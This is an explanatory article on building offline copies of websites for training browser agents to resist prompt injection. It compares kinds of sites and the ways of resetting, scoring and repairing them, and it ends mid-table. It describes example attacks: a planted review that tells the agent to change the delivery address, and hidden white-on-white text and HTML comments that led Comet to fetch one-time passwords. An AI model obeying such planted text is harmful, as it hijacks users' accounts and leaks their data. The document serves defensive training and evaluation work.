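# Offline website replicas for training browser agents to resist prompt injection

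## What a browser agent reads and why it is trained offline

A browser agent is a language model that operates websites for a person. The person types a request, and the model reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it judges the request complete. Such agents reached ordinary users in 2025. Perplexity announced its Comet browser that July, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode, in October. Anthropic offers Claude as a Chrome extension. The agent often works in a browser where the user is already logged in, so it can reach their mail, shopping accounts and sometimes their bank. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, and an attacker who gets a few sentences onto a page can try to divert it from the user's request. One way to train a model to resist such attacks is to expose it to them on copied or invented websites that run on the developer's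 own machines.

### The loop

Suppose a developer runs a copy of an online shop, and a user asks the agent to put the cheapest well-rated lamp in the cart. The agent receives the shop's front page and the request as input and produces one action: type "lamp" into the search box. The browser carries out the action, the shop's server returns a page of results, and that page becomes the next input. Over a few more rounds, the agent sorts the list by price, opens a lamp with a good rating, brings up its reviews and clicks the button that adds it to the cart. The agent then reports that it is finished, and the run ends.

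*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. At step *t* the site is in some state *s*, and the agent receives an observation *o*, which is the current page. The agent picks an action *a* based on the instruction, the current page and whatever it keeps of earlier pages and actions. The site then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new page. Each page shows only part of the state. In the lamp shop, the database holds the customer's delivery address at every step, whether or not the current page displays it.

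A browser agent has a small set of actions. *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 offline copies of real websites, gives its agent thirteen: pointer and keyboard actions, scrolling, moving between addresses and tabs, waiting, and one that ends the run with an answer. To click on something, the agent must also specify its screen coordinates or element number. In the copied shop in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), for example, an agent that sees the number 1582 beside "Add to Cart" clicks the button by giving that number.

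Browser agents differ in how much of their history they keep. The WebHarbor agent keeps only the current screenshot and a text record of its earlier reasoning and actions. Enomoto and colleagues found that also giving the agent the four previous pages raised the success rate of GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, from 55.8% to 58.8%, but required roughly four times as much input. Keeping earlier pages is also a security risk, because the agent keeps anything an attacker wrote on them.

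### Four views of one page

When a page loads, the browser builds the document object model (DOM), a tree of everything on the page, including parts that visitors don't see. Developers can give the agent the page in several forms, all derived from this tree. HTML is the tree written out as markup. Plain text keeps the words and drops the structure. The accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers, lists the page's elements with their roles and labels, so a cart button appears as a button named "Add to Cart". A screenshot is an image of the page.

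A page's accessibility tree is much smaller than its HTML. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) describes a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes over 100 lines of HTML but two lines of accessibility tree. Enomoto and colleagues measured about 6,700 tokens (word fragments) per step for the tree and about 56,700 for the HTML on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow.

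Developers have long trimmed pages for that reason, but the right amount of trimming depends on the model. With HTML in place of the tree, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort completed 73.3% of tasks, up from 55.8%, while the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Enomoto and colleagues examined the failed clicks. Their HTML included the stacking order of elements, and they suspect that the stronger models used it to avoid clicking on covered elements. The weaker model more often named elements that did not exist.

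Neither the screenshot nor the accessibility tree gives an agent a complete view of the page. Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, reports that models working from screenshots miss small targets such as the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. The accessibility tree relies on site owners to label their buttons, and many don't.

The form in which an agent receives a page determines which of an attacker's words it can read. An agent that reads raw HTML sees comments in the page's code, for example, but these don't appear in a screenshot. In a small test, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in a calendar application succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added, a difference well within chance. Both conditions included the tree, so the test does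 not show how an agent fares with screenshots alone.

### An order in a product review

Suppose one of the lamp's reviews contains an instruction to change the delivery address on the account. If the agent obeys, it opens the account page and edits the address, and the user's next order goes to a stranger. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions like this one in content the agent reads, in order to divert it from the user's request.

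*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of attack on a forum, where an instruction sits deep in a long comment thread that the user has asked the agent to summarise. Such attacks have worked on Comet, a browser already released to the public. Vardanyan reports that security researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. When asked only to summarise the page, Comet also fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

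The agent can't ignore the text on a page, because the page also contains the prices, buttons and form fields it needs. The request for a *well-rated* lamp sends it to the reviews, which is where the attacker wrote. Pages also contain directions that the agent should follow, such as choosing a colour before adding an item to the cart. All of this reaches the model in the same input as the planted sentence, with no reliable mark of who wrote what, so the agent has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request or replaces it. Zhang and colleagues, who built a detector for planted instructions, included harmless text that resembles an attack in their test pages, so that a detector could not score well by reacting to suspicious wording alone.

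Developers disagree about how far training can protect a model from prompt injection. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that adapted to what it saw and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with Anthropic's newer safeguards, a rate the company still called a meaningful risk. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reported that no attack in the company's initial evaluation succeeded against three newer models, even without the extra safeguards. This is progress, but Anthropic first wrote that evaluation for the extension's pilot, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks devised since.

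Vardanyan draws a harsher conclusion, arguing that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to a user's bank and email, so the limits should be set in ordinary program code that the model cannot override. He has a product built on that principle, so he has a stake in the argument. Training is still useful, though. Code can forbid all address changes, but some users will want their agent to change an address, and then the agent has to rely on the model's own judgement.

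### What training demands of a website

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For a browser agent, one attempt, or episode, is a whole run from the first page to the final answer. The method needs a great many episodes, the same starting point for each attempt at a task, and automatic scoring.

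The WebHarbor team trained its agent for 100 rounds, each with 48 tasks and five attempts per task, and allowed up to 50 browser steps per attempt. That makes 24,000 episodes, not counting groups discarded because all five attempts earned the same score. Attempts at the same task need to start from an identical site because the procedure grades them against each other. If the cheapest lamp sold out between the second attempt and the third, the agent would get credit or blame for a change in the shop's stock. Resetting a copied site took about seven seconds.

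### Why the live web won't do

A real shop does not meet these demands, starting with safety. An agent in training makes mistakes constantly, and on a live site those mistakes affect real orders and real people. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, list interfering with other users and breaking a platform's rules among the dangers. They add that sites often block agents altogether with traffic-screening services such as Cloudflare or with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots.

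The WebHarbor team measured this disruption on two common benchmarks that run on live sites. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager obsolete. One WebVoyager task requires a business-class flight on 15 March 2024, which can no longer be booked. The 38% figure will depend on where the traffic comes from, since sites are more likely to block traffic from data centres than from homes. When Microsoft's researchers ran the same model on WebVoyager twice, it scored 50.9% from their own machines and 66.5% through a hosted browser service that gets past many of the blocks. A score that moves by fifteen points for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices is a poor training signal.

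Microsoft's *Echoverse* is a set of twelve sites built for training agents. Its rationale is that the work people most want to hand over sits in closed systems such as email, banking and health records. On the live versions of these services, every attempt writes to a real account, nothing resets between tries, and the underlying state is hidden, so the developer has to rebuild the service with their own database. Test accounts on the real service would reduce the first problem but not the other two. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a training project for computer-use agents, also uses synthetic sites for tasks behind a login and for irreversible actions, and it resets the database between attempts.

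The objection most relevant to injection is that a live site's state is hidden from the developer. In the lamp shop, the developer needs to know after each run whether the right lamp is in the cart and whether the delivery address is still the customer's. On a copy, a short program looks up both in the database. On a live shop, the developer has only the final pages and usually asks a second model to judge them from screenshots. Microsoft's researchers warn that an agent trained this way learns the judge's blind spots. An agent that changed the address and then went back to finish the purchase could leave a last screen that looks normal.

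Developers who own a site's database do not always use it to score training. In the WebHarbor run, GPT-4.1 scored the agent from its answer, actions and recent screenshots, while the checking programs only logged their results, because the team wanted to match the method used for an earlier agent trained on live sites. Microsoft also used GPT-4.1 in scoring its reinforcement learning runs.

Microsoft objects that even public sites that need no login "will not hold still". Page designs change, listings expire, and hosts slow down or block automated visitors. These problems are manageable in an occasional test but not in training, which repeats a task thousands of times.

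A stable copy of a site can still teach an agent the wrong habits. Microsoft's researchers trained a model on two versions of the same subject matter, a shallow one with short, self-contained tasks and a deep one with tasks whose later steps depended on earlier ones, and then tested it on live sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the shallow version lowered the score from 80% to 75%, while the deep version raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the shallow version left the score at 48% and the deep version raised it to 65%. The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, so its results are suggestive. Training on all twelve sites raised a small model's average on Microsoft's own environments from 36.5% to 67.1%, but its score on the live WebVoyager tasks only from 66.5% to 71.5%.

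Agents can also be trained on the live web. Yang and colleagues trained the agent OpenWebRL on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites, and it became a strong open model. The WebHarbor team trained the same initial model on offline copies of websites and reported an average of 75.8% on the two live benchmarks, against OpenWebRL's 70.6%. OpenWebRL's developers measured its scores themselves, so the gap may partly reflect different test conditions. At the least, training offline did not make the agent perform worse on these benchmarks.

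Training against injections adds another difficulty because the developer has to put the attack on the page. On a live shop, that would mean posting the malicious review where real customers and their agents could read it. The developer could instead alter the page on its way to the agent's browser, so that nobody else sees the review, but an agent that obeyed it would still change the address on a real account.

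## Choosing a kind of offline website

Offline websites range from the software of a real online shop, filled with copied products, to a language model that generates each page as the agent clicks. Most of them can teach an agent to find a lamp and put it in a cart. Training an agent to resist prompt injection also requires a site where strangers can post text and where the agent's actions can have consequences the user did not want.

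In the lamp shop, the attacker needs an account that can post a review, and the shop has to show that review to the agent. The agent must also be able to do damage, so the shop needs an address form that saves what the agent types. As in ordinary training, the site must reset and a program must be able to check the result. The number of available sites also matters, since a model trained on attacks in only one shop may learn that shop's quirks.

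### Real software with copied content

The offline website closest to a live one runs the same software that live sites use, installed on the developer's own machine. WebArena takes this approach. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories and picked the four most prominent: shopping, forums, software development and content management. For each category, they installed open-source software and loaded it with data.

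WebArena's shop runs on Adobe Magento, an e-commerce platform, and sells about 90,000 products, with reviews. Its forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and holds 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities. GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code, publishes its source, so WebArena runs GitLab itself with 300 copied repositories. The fourth site is Magento's administration portal, where a shop owner manages products and customers. A map of the north-eastern United States and an offline English Wikipedia serve as reference sites.

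*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reused the shop and the forum for tasks that depend on pictures. It added a Craigslist-style classifieds site, which runs on the open-source program OSClass and contains 65,955 listings. Together, the two projects offer seven sites.

Strangers can post on only some of these sites. The forum is the easiest case. WebArena's own tasks include posting a question and opening a forum account, so a developer can register the attacker as an ordinary member and post from that account. The GitLab copy has discussion threads about bugs (issues) and proposed changes (merge requests). Visitors to the classifieds site can publish listings, comment and leave reviews. The shop also accepts reviews, and one VisualWebArena task has the agent write one after buying chocolate bars. By default, Magento holds new reviews until an administrator approves them, so the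 developer may also have to approve the attacker's reviews.

Vandals can edit the real Wikipedia but not WebArena's copy, which has no edit form because WebArena serves it through Kiwix, a program for reading saved archives offline. The map is likewise for looking up places and routes. Only staff can log in to the administration portal, but it does contain customers' reviews, and one WebArena task is to delete reviews by a scammer. Each WebArena site has its own database, however, so a review posted in the copied shop never appears in the portal.

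Developers can get around these limits. *SkillWeaver* (2025) points out that anyone who hosts WebArena has the source code and administrative access to its sites, so a developer can write a planted sentence straight into the portal's database or replace a page of the wiki. The agent reads the same words as if an outsider had posted them, but this doesn't show that an outsider could have put them there, because no form has checked the text's length, stripped its formatting or sent it to a moderator.

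WebArena also gives an attacker something to target, because the agent starts each task already logged in as a customer with more than 35 past orders, a programmer with private projects or a shop owner who can change everything. The instructions for WebArena's original agents mention a page that lists the account names and passwords for all the sites. This is convenient in ordinary testing, but few real users would leave such a page open to an attacker, so a developer should remove it or deliberately treat it as a secret to protect.

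WebArena checks results with programs that query the site's database, call its API or read an element of a page. A developer can write a separate program of this kind to check whether the attacker's goal was met. Koh and colleagues sometimes have to use an image model to judge whether a chosen item is, say, a green polo shirt. Attackers' goals are usually easier to check, for example by looking for a particular address in the database.

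Resetting is slower. Zhou and colleagues package each site with its data in a Docker container, an isolated bundle that runs the same way on any machine. To reset a site, the developer deletes the container and starts a new one, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. They point out that many tasks only read the site and need no reset. That saving disappears under attack, because an agent sent only to find a price may change an address. At a minute per reset, resetting for 24,000 episodes, the size of WebHarbor's run, would take 400 hours on one machine. Parallel copies would shorten the wait but need more hardware.

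The small number of sites is the bigger drawback for training. In *Weblica*, an Apple project to mass-produce training sites, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) object that earlier reinforcement learning on WebArena's sites covered only a few subject areas and missed the variety of the real web.

### Rebuilt copies of commercial sites

The source code for Amazon and Gmail is not public, so a developer who wants a copy of such a service has to rebuild it. REAL, a benchmark for browser agents, offers copies of 11 commercial sites, including mail, calendar and shopping. The copies are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result.

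Mail and calendar sites are especially useful for studying injection because they are designed to accept text from outsiders. An attacker can email the user without an account on the user's mail service. The inbox also holds information worth stealing, and the agent can send mail, so an attacker can deliver an injection and receive stolen data through the same site.

Coding agents have made rebuilding a website much less work. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of a real site and had it write a working copy, try that copy in a browser and repair what failed. WebHarbor's 153 copies were also built with coding agents. *WebAnything* (2026) starts from a site's address, requires no manual work on individual sites, and has produced 244 sites in 14 subject areas. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), Microsoft's recipe for training a small computer-use model, extends WebHarbor's copies and restores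 each one from a stored starting database for every episode.

A website copy with a database behind it meets most of the needs of injection training, but it may not give an attacker a way to plant text where the user will see it. A coding agent that works from screenshots rebuilds what they show, and a screenshot of a review page doesn't show what happens when a second customer submits a review. Chae and colleagues say that their copies are not identical to the originals but keep the functions that training needs. However, they trained on ordinary tasks, which did not require support for a hostile customer. A developer who plans attacks should ask the builder for a second account, a working review form and a page where the first user will see the submitted review.

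### Invented sites

A synthetic site is invented rather than copied from a particular website. A generator takes a short description, such as "online bookstore", and writes the pages, products and tasks. WebArena-Infinity and InfiniteWeb are generators of this kind, while Weblica-Synth, the synthetic half of Weblica, is a collection of 2,810 finished sites.

In *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model first proposes eight to ten tasks a visitor might carry out on a site, then works out which data and functions those tasks need, and only then writes the pages. Each site costs about $1.93 to generate, so 600 sites come to roughly $1,160. The team generated that many in about two hours by running the jobs in parallel.

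These sites store nothing on a server. A script on the home page writes the products and other data into localStorage, a small storage area that the browser keeps for each site. Later clicks update that data, so an item stays in the cart from page to page. The developer resets the site by clearing localStorage and loading the original data again. Weblica-Synth uses localStorage too, and Kar and colleagues report that a reset takes between 50 and 150 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds, 24,000 resets take one hour. Faster sites cut total training time by only about 30–40%, because the model still needs time to compute each action.

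InfiniteWeb also writes a checking program for each task. For a newsletter sign-up, the program gives 35% of the credit for submitting a valid address with the right option ticked, 30% for a matching record in the store and 35% for reaching the confirmation. Partial credit would suit the scoring of attacks, because it could separate an agent that only opened the address form from one that saved the attacker's address. Human reviewers examined 100 tasks, and 95 passed on both task clarity and the accuracy of the checking program.

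Weblica-Synth has no such programs. Kar and colleagues score runs with GPT-4o, which looks at the screenshots and actions and agrees with human judges 88% of the time. An error rate of about one in eight may be tolerable for checking whether the agent found the right hairdresser, but it is too high for checking whether a rare attack succeeded. The judge also reads the planted text, which could mislead it too. Weblica-Synth keeps its state in localStorage, though, so a developer could add a program to read it.

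InfiniteWeb's design makes injection training harder. Its prompts tell the generator to build for a single user, without login pages, user records or support for several people, so a stranger cannot open an account and post a review. Instead, the developer has to write the planted review into the data that the home page loads. This may look the same to the agent, but the site cannot show whether a real shop would have let the attacker post the review.

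The other problem is that the generator tests only the functions that its tasks use. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors elsewhere do no harm, because an agent in training stays within the part of the site that its tasks involve. But an injection is meant to draw the agent out of that part. If no task involves a delivery address, the address page may be broken or missing, and the agent will look safe because the attack could not have succeeded. Including the attacker's goals in the task list from the start fixes this, because the generator then builds and tests the pages they require.

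The difficulty of the sites can distort results in the same direction. InfiniteWeb trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scored 7.4% on the paper's ordinary tasks before training. A model that seldom completes ordinary tasks will also seldom complete an attacker's task. As it becomes more competent, attacks could succeed more often even if it is no easier to fool.

Synthetic sites also differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model separately on 600 tasks from InfiniteWeb and on 600 tasks from sites written by a general coding agent. Its score on the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web rose from 23.0% to 28.7% with InfiniteWeb, but only to 23.7% with the coding agent's sites. InfiniteWeb is their own product, so the comparison may overstate the gap. A plausible reason for the gap is that InfiniteWeb's sites were larger, with 12.6 pages on average against 4.9 for the coding agent's.

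A generator also tends to repeat itself. Kar and colleagues found that their sites drifted towards one narrow style until they drew each new site's subject from a list of 1,160 and its visual style from a list of 961. In injection training, planted text is likely to have the same problem. If the generator writes every review in the same voice, the attacker's sentence is easy to spot.

### Recorded traffic and saved pages

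A developer can also replay saved copies of real pages without running the site's server. When a browser opens a page, it sends requests to a server and receives responses. A recorder saves each request with its response. During training, a local program returns the saved response whenever the agent's browser sends a matching request.

Weblica-Cache, the recorded half of Weblica, contains 15,600 recorded environments and tasks. A model first browses a real site while the system records the traffic. A second pass finds requests that no longer match the recording, usually because they include the time or a session code that changes at every visit. The system then writes rules that ignore those parts and tests the recording with the network cut off. Kar and colleagues keep only the sessions in which an agent can still complete the task.

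In a recorded site, the agent sees a real commercial page with its banners and menus, and the page's scripts still run. But no server saves what the agent does. If the agent submits a new address, the replay program returns the recorded response to a similar request, if it has one. Kar and colleagues call the recordings static snapshots and generate synthetic sites partly to cover tasks that depend on saved changes.

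With a recorded website, the developer can edit a stored response so that a review contains a planted instruction, then watch whether the agent starts to obey it. But a recording covers only the pages that one agent needed for one task, so a diverted agent will probably request a page that nobody recorded and be unable to complete the attack. The developer can therefore penalize the first step toward obeying the instruction but can't measure how often the attack would have succeeded.

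Saved pages without replay are more limited still. Mind2Web, a dataset of human demonstrations, covers 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Zhou and colleagues criticize this format because the agent can reach only the saved pages and is scored on whether its actions match the human's, even if another route would have worked. A developer can still plant a sentence in one saved page and compare the model's next action with and without it. This test is easy to run and uses real pages, but it covers only one decision at a time.

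The evidence slightly favors synthetic sites over recordings of real pages for training general browsing skill. Kar and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on recordings and another only on synthetic sites. On Online-Mind2Web, the model scored 28.6% before this training, 35.3% after training on recordings, and 39.2% after training on synthetic sites. Recordings were marginally ahead on DeepShop, a shopping test, with 35.8% against 34.2%. Neither experiment included planted attacks, so the ranking may not hold for resistance to them. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) used both halves of Weblica for *MintAct*, a later Apple model, and relied on the synthetic half for tasks that change stored data.

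### Small test pages

MiniWoB++ is a collection of just over a hundred small pages, each with one short task, such as clicking a named button or filling in a form. A script in the page immediately checks whether the agent succeeded, and reloading restores the page. Zhou and colleagues compare environments and credit MiniWoB++ with real interaction and checking results properly, but not with realism or the variety of tasks that people do on the web.

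The pages have no accounts, so only the developer can add text to them. An attack on such a page is a simple test in which the developer plants a line in a list instructing the agent to click the wrong button. These tests are still useful for finding faults in the training program. If the planted line never reaches the model, or the score fails to drop when the agent obeys it, a developer will find out much faster here than on a copy of GitLab. Good results on these pages are almost no evidence of how the agent would perform on a mail service, where the attacker's message sits among dozens of legitimate ones.

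### Web world models

The last option is a web world model, which replaces the site with a language model. The model receives the current page and the agent's action and writes the page that would probably come next. If the agent clicks "Add to Cart" on a lamp's page, the model writes a cart page with the lamp in it. The developer can describe a bank, a clinic or a tax office in a paragraph and start training without building a site.

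When a model generates the pages without an underlying site, the delivery address exists only in the text the model has written so far, and a later page may contradict an earlier one. Developers can easily restart from the same first page, but later pages can differ between runs unless they fix the model's random choices. They can put the planted review in the first page or ask the model to include one. There is no database for a program to query, so a judge has to decide from the generated pages whether the attack worked.

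World models have another weakness when used for injection, because the model that writes the next page also reads the planted instruction. It may write a page on which the address has changed although the agent never opened the address form, and the agent is then wrongly blamed for the change. It may also leave out harm that a click would have caused on a real site. A developer can catch some of these errors by comparing each page with the action that led to it, but an ordinary site with a database is probably less trouble than making those checks.

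### Matching the site to the purpose

The options compare as follows on the needs of an injection trainer.

| Kind of site | Do actions change stored data? | Reset | Can an outsider add text as a real user would? | Can a program check the attacker's goal? | Distinct sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real software with copied content (WebArena, VisualWebArena) | Yes, in the site's database | Restart the container: seconds to a minute | Yes on the forum, GitLab, shop and classifieds; no on the wiki | Yes | 7 |
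| Rebuilt commercial sites (REAL, WebHarbor, WebAnything) | Yes, if the copy has a database | Restore the starting data: about 7 seconds in WebHarbor | Only if the builder included the route | Yes, if the copy has a database | 11, 153 and 244 |
| Synthetic sites (InfiniteWeb, Weblica-Synth) | Yes, in the browser's store | Reload the starting data: under a second in Weblica-Synth | No in InfiniteWeb, which builds for one user | Yes in InfiniteWeb; Weblica-Synth uses a model as judge | Thousands |
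| Recorded traffic (Weblica-Cache) | No | Replay from the start | No; the developer edits the recording | Only the first steps | 15,600 environments |
| Saved pages (Mind2Web) | No | Not needed | No; the developer edits the page | Only the next action | 137 |
| Small test pages (MiniWoB++) | Only within the page | Reload | No | Yes, for toy goals | Just over 100 pages |
| Web world models | No | Start again, with possible variation | No; the developer writes it in | No; a model has to judge | No fixed limit |

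The choice should depend on the attacker's goal. If the goal ends in a lasting change, such as a new address, a sent message or a deleted repository, the developer needs a site that stores the change and a program that can read it. The site must then be real software, or a rebuilt or synthetic site whose builder knew about the goal in advance. For attacks through mail or a calendar, a rebuilt site is the natural choice, because WebArena has neither.

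To teach a model to ignore planted instructions on pages of every appearance, variety matters more than simulating every consequence of the agent's actions. Synthetic sites supply variety cheaply. Recordings add the clutter of real pages, and they are suitable as long as the developer scores only the agent's first wrong step. Mixing the two may not help. Kar and colleagues tried several proportions and found no gain in general browsing skill, though they suspect that a better order of training would help. Small test pages are for debugging, and world models are best for drafting situations that the developer then rebuilds on a site with real storage.

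Claims about how often an attack succeeds need the strictest setting, in which the attacker uses an outsider's account and an ordinary form, and a database check shows whether the attack worked. Of the sites above, WebArena's forum and GitLab meet these conditions with the least extra work. Few other sites meet them, so a developer who trains on these two has little left for a fair test. It makes more sense to train on generated sites and keep WebArena's for measurement.

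## Building a replica and checking that it works

A coding agent can build a shop that looks right in a screenshot but doesn't work when someone clicks on it. When the WebHarbor team inspected a pilot batch of 26 copied sites, 13 had visual defects, such as photographs that did not match the product description, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. A dead button wastes some runs in any training, and in injection training it can also make an agent that obeyed the attacker look safe, because the harmful action doesn't go through.

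The suite has 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. Its 57 contributors built it with coding agents over about five months and published the instructions they gave the agents at each stage, so other developers can follow the same procedure.

### Listing what the tasks need

Copying all of Amazon is infeasible, so WebHarbor copies only what a chosen set of tasks needs. For each task, it lists where the task starts and ends, which items and details the agent has to see, which actions the agent must take, and which changes the site must store. The lamp task from the earlier example needs a front page, a search box, a list that sorts by price, product pages with ratings, and a cart that adds one row to the database. If the developer also plans an attack on the delivery address, the replica needs an account page, an address form and a table of addresses as well.

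The team began with the 15 sites and 643 tasks of the WebVoyager benchmark. They then added every site in Online-Mind2Web but wrote new tasks for them, because that benchmark's tasks mostly involve looking things up. Contributors listed each site's main functions, a language model expanded these into candidate tasks, and contributors cut and corrected the tasks. About 65% of the final tasks only search for information, but 36% change stored data and 32% require a login. The last two groups are useful for injection training even when the user's request is harmless, because a site that supports them has an account and records that an attacker could damage.

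For each site, the coding agent drafts 15 to 20 tasks of varying length. At least three must take five or more steps, and two more must be ambiguous. For example, the customer might ask to cancel "my booking" when the account holds several, and the browser agent should ask which one instead of guessing. A task must not contain the answer or any hint about scoring.

### Exploring the original and writing the copy

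The coding agent visits the real site through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a browser. It records how the pages link to each other, what their addresses look like, and how search, login and forms behave. The WebHarbor team forbids it from simply downloading the page source, because many sites use scripts to build their pages after loading, so the source alone would not show what a visitor sees.

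The agent then writes a server in Python, page templates that reproduce the layout, and a database in a single SQLite file. Every visible filter, tab and sort control has to do something. Images come from the original site or from similar public pictures. The average copy has 37 pages, about 1,300 images and 6,600 lines of code. The copies are weakest on interactive maps and live price tickers, which the team replaces or approximates with static versions.

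Chae and colleagues' system, VeriEnv, is cheaper. Its coding agent works from screenshots, without human review of each site. Building a site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. WebHarbor's reviewers spent two or three rounds of one to two hours on each site, or about 300 to 900 hours for the whole suite.

VeriEnv's savings come with some loss of reliability. Four graduate students checked a sample of its sites and tasks and found that about 90% of the functions worked. Navigation and forms always worked, but search failed in 19% of cases and filters in 12%. The students rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5, so the faults were hard to see without clicking. In one count of 136 target sites, 39 never became usable, mostly because the coding agent had not written a script to start the server or could not generate valid tasks. Chae and colleagues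 also found that two of the three coding tools they tried often stopped before finishing the site.

### Near misses and leaked answers

A replica shop can work correctly and still be too easy. If it sells only one lamp, an agent asked to buy a lamp will always succeed by clicking the first search result, and training will reward that behavior.

The WebHarbor team adds near misses, which are items that meet every condition of a task except one. For a task about the cheapest well-rated lamp with a dimmer, the shop needs a cheaper lamp with poor ratings, a well-rated one without a dimmer, and a suitable one that is out of stock. The ordinary search for a task should return at least six items. One to three may meet every condition, at least five should fail exactly one, and the full matches should make up no more than half of the list.

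Pages can also give the answer away. The team's instructions list the usual leaks:

- an item's name contains the detail that the task asks about
- the result list shows a count that the agent should have worked out
- the default order puts the right item first
- a heading repeats the wording of the task

To find a leak, the coding agent runs the search that the task naturally calls for, then checks whether the answer is on the results page before opening any item. During training, one sign of a leak is that even a weak model finishes a supposedly long task in two or three steps. The agent then learns to stop reading early. This would make it look safer than it is in an injection test, because an agent that never opens the reviews never sees the instruction planted there.

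Adding items can make the data contradict each other. If the team lowers a lamp's price to make it a near miss, the product card, the description and the order history must all change to match. The team treats the structured record in the database as correct and regenerates everything else from it.

### Running every task and repairing what breaks

Once the site is built, the coding agent attempts every task on it from the starting state. When it reaches something the site cannot do, it stops, adds the missing page, record or form, resets the site and runs the task again. It must attempt the tasks by clicking and typing in a real browser, because sending requests straight to the server, though quicker, would skip hidden form fields, login redirects and checks that run in the page.

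Human reviewers then compare the copy with the original, do each task themselves and report any faults to the coding agent. They repeat the affected tasks until they approve the site.

VeriEnv instead checks that a program can solve each task. Along with each site, the coding agent writes a Python interface for reading and changing the site's data directly. A model then writes each task together with a short program that solves it through this interface. For example, one task asks for the first apartment in Columbus, Ohio, when listings are sorted from lowest to highest price. The program requests the same sorted list and stores the first entry's name and price as the expected answer. If the program fails, the task is invalid, and the developer catches it before training.

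This method is fast and needs no human, but the program never uses the page itself. It can sort the apartments correctly even when the sort button the agent has to press is broken. The graduate students found that 10% of the tasks they tried were impossible on the site as described. Developers who use this method should also have an agent complete each task in the browser at least once.

### Repairing sites automatically

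In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the reviewer's job. They used a language model to generate 500 sites from short descriptions, covering fields such as shopping, banking and healthcare. The sites aren't copies of real ones, but the same checks would work on a replica. Only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites were possible to complete.

One example task asks the agent to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. As first built, the replica shop had four faults, none of them obvious from a single page. The route to the cart was missing. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but stored nothing. The scoring program looked for an order with the status "placed", which no button on the site could set. No agent could have completed the task, and training would have counted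 every attempt as the agent's failure.

Their repair process starts with an ordinary program that follows links from the home page to find dead links and pages that nothing leads to. The program also checks that every value on a page has a matching field in the database. Four GPT-4 checkers then look for subtler problems: missing page elements, implausible content such as "TBD" in a price field, contradictions between pages, and tasks that cannot be finished. To check whether a task can be finished, the system searches for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that completes it. The system first repairs severe faults and those that cause others, and after each repair it rechecks only the parts of the site near the change.

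Three rounds of this raised the share of tasks that were possible to 90.7%. The full process reached 94.8%, with 18 minutes of checking and repair per site. The simple program alone reached 53.2%, so most of the improvement came from checks that require some understanding of the site.

The 94.8% could be too high because it came from the same search that guided the repairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program separately, which gave 92.9%, and replayed a sample of tasks by hand, which gave 91.7%. They did the replays themselves, so this is not a fully independent audit, but the three figures are close.

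### Which defects do the most harm

Zhang and colleagues put individual faults back into repaired sites and trained the same model on each version. Missing submit buttons, unreachable forms and impossible success conditions lowered the trained model's success the most. Dead links were also harmful when they cut off a page that the task needed. Implausible content was the most common fault on the raw sites but often did little damage.

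WebHarbor's training run discards any group of five attempts with equal scores, so an impossible task teaches the model nothing and wastes five attempts. The method in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* learns from each attempt, so an impossible task can push the model away from sensible actions. With either method, the sign of an impossible task is that every model scores zero on it, including models far stronger than the one in training.

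Intermittent faults are worse for the WebHarbor method than constant ones. If a form works for short addresses but fails for long ones, the five attempts get different scores, and the agent learns from a difference unrelated to its judgement.

Stored data also need protection from invalid changes. In these invented sites, a language model decides how the database should change when the agent presses a button such as "Place order", and a program rejects any change to fields that the button isn't allowed to alter. Without that program, almost as many tasks remained possible, but invalid changes rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the trained model's success rate on unseen synthetic sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. This protection matters even more for injection training, because an accidental change to an address looks like a successful attack.

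Training on repaired sites also helped on sites from other projects. The table gives the success rates of a small model after three kinds of training.

| Training condition | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
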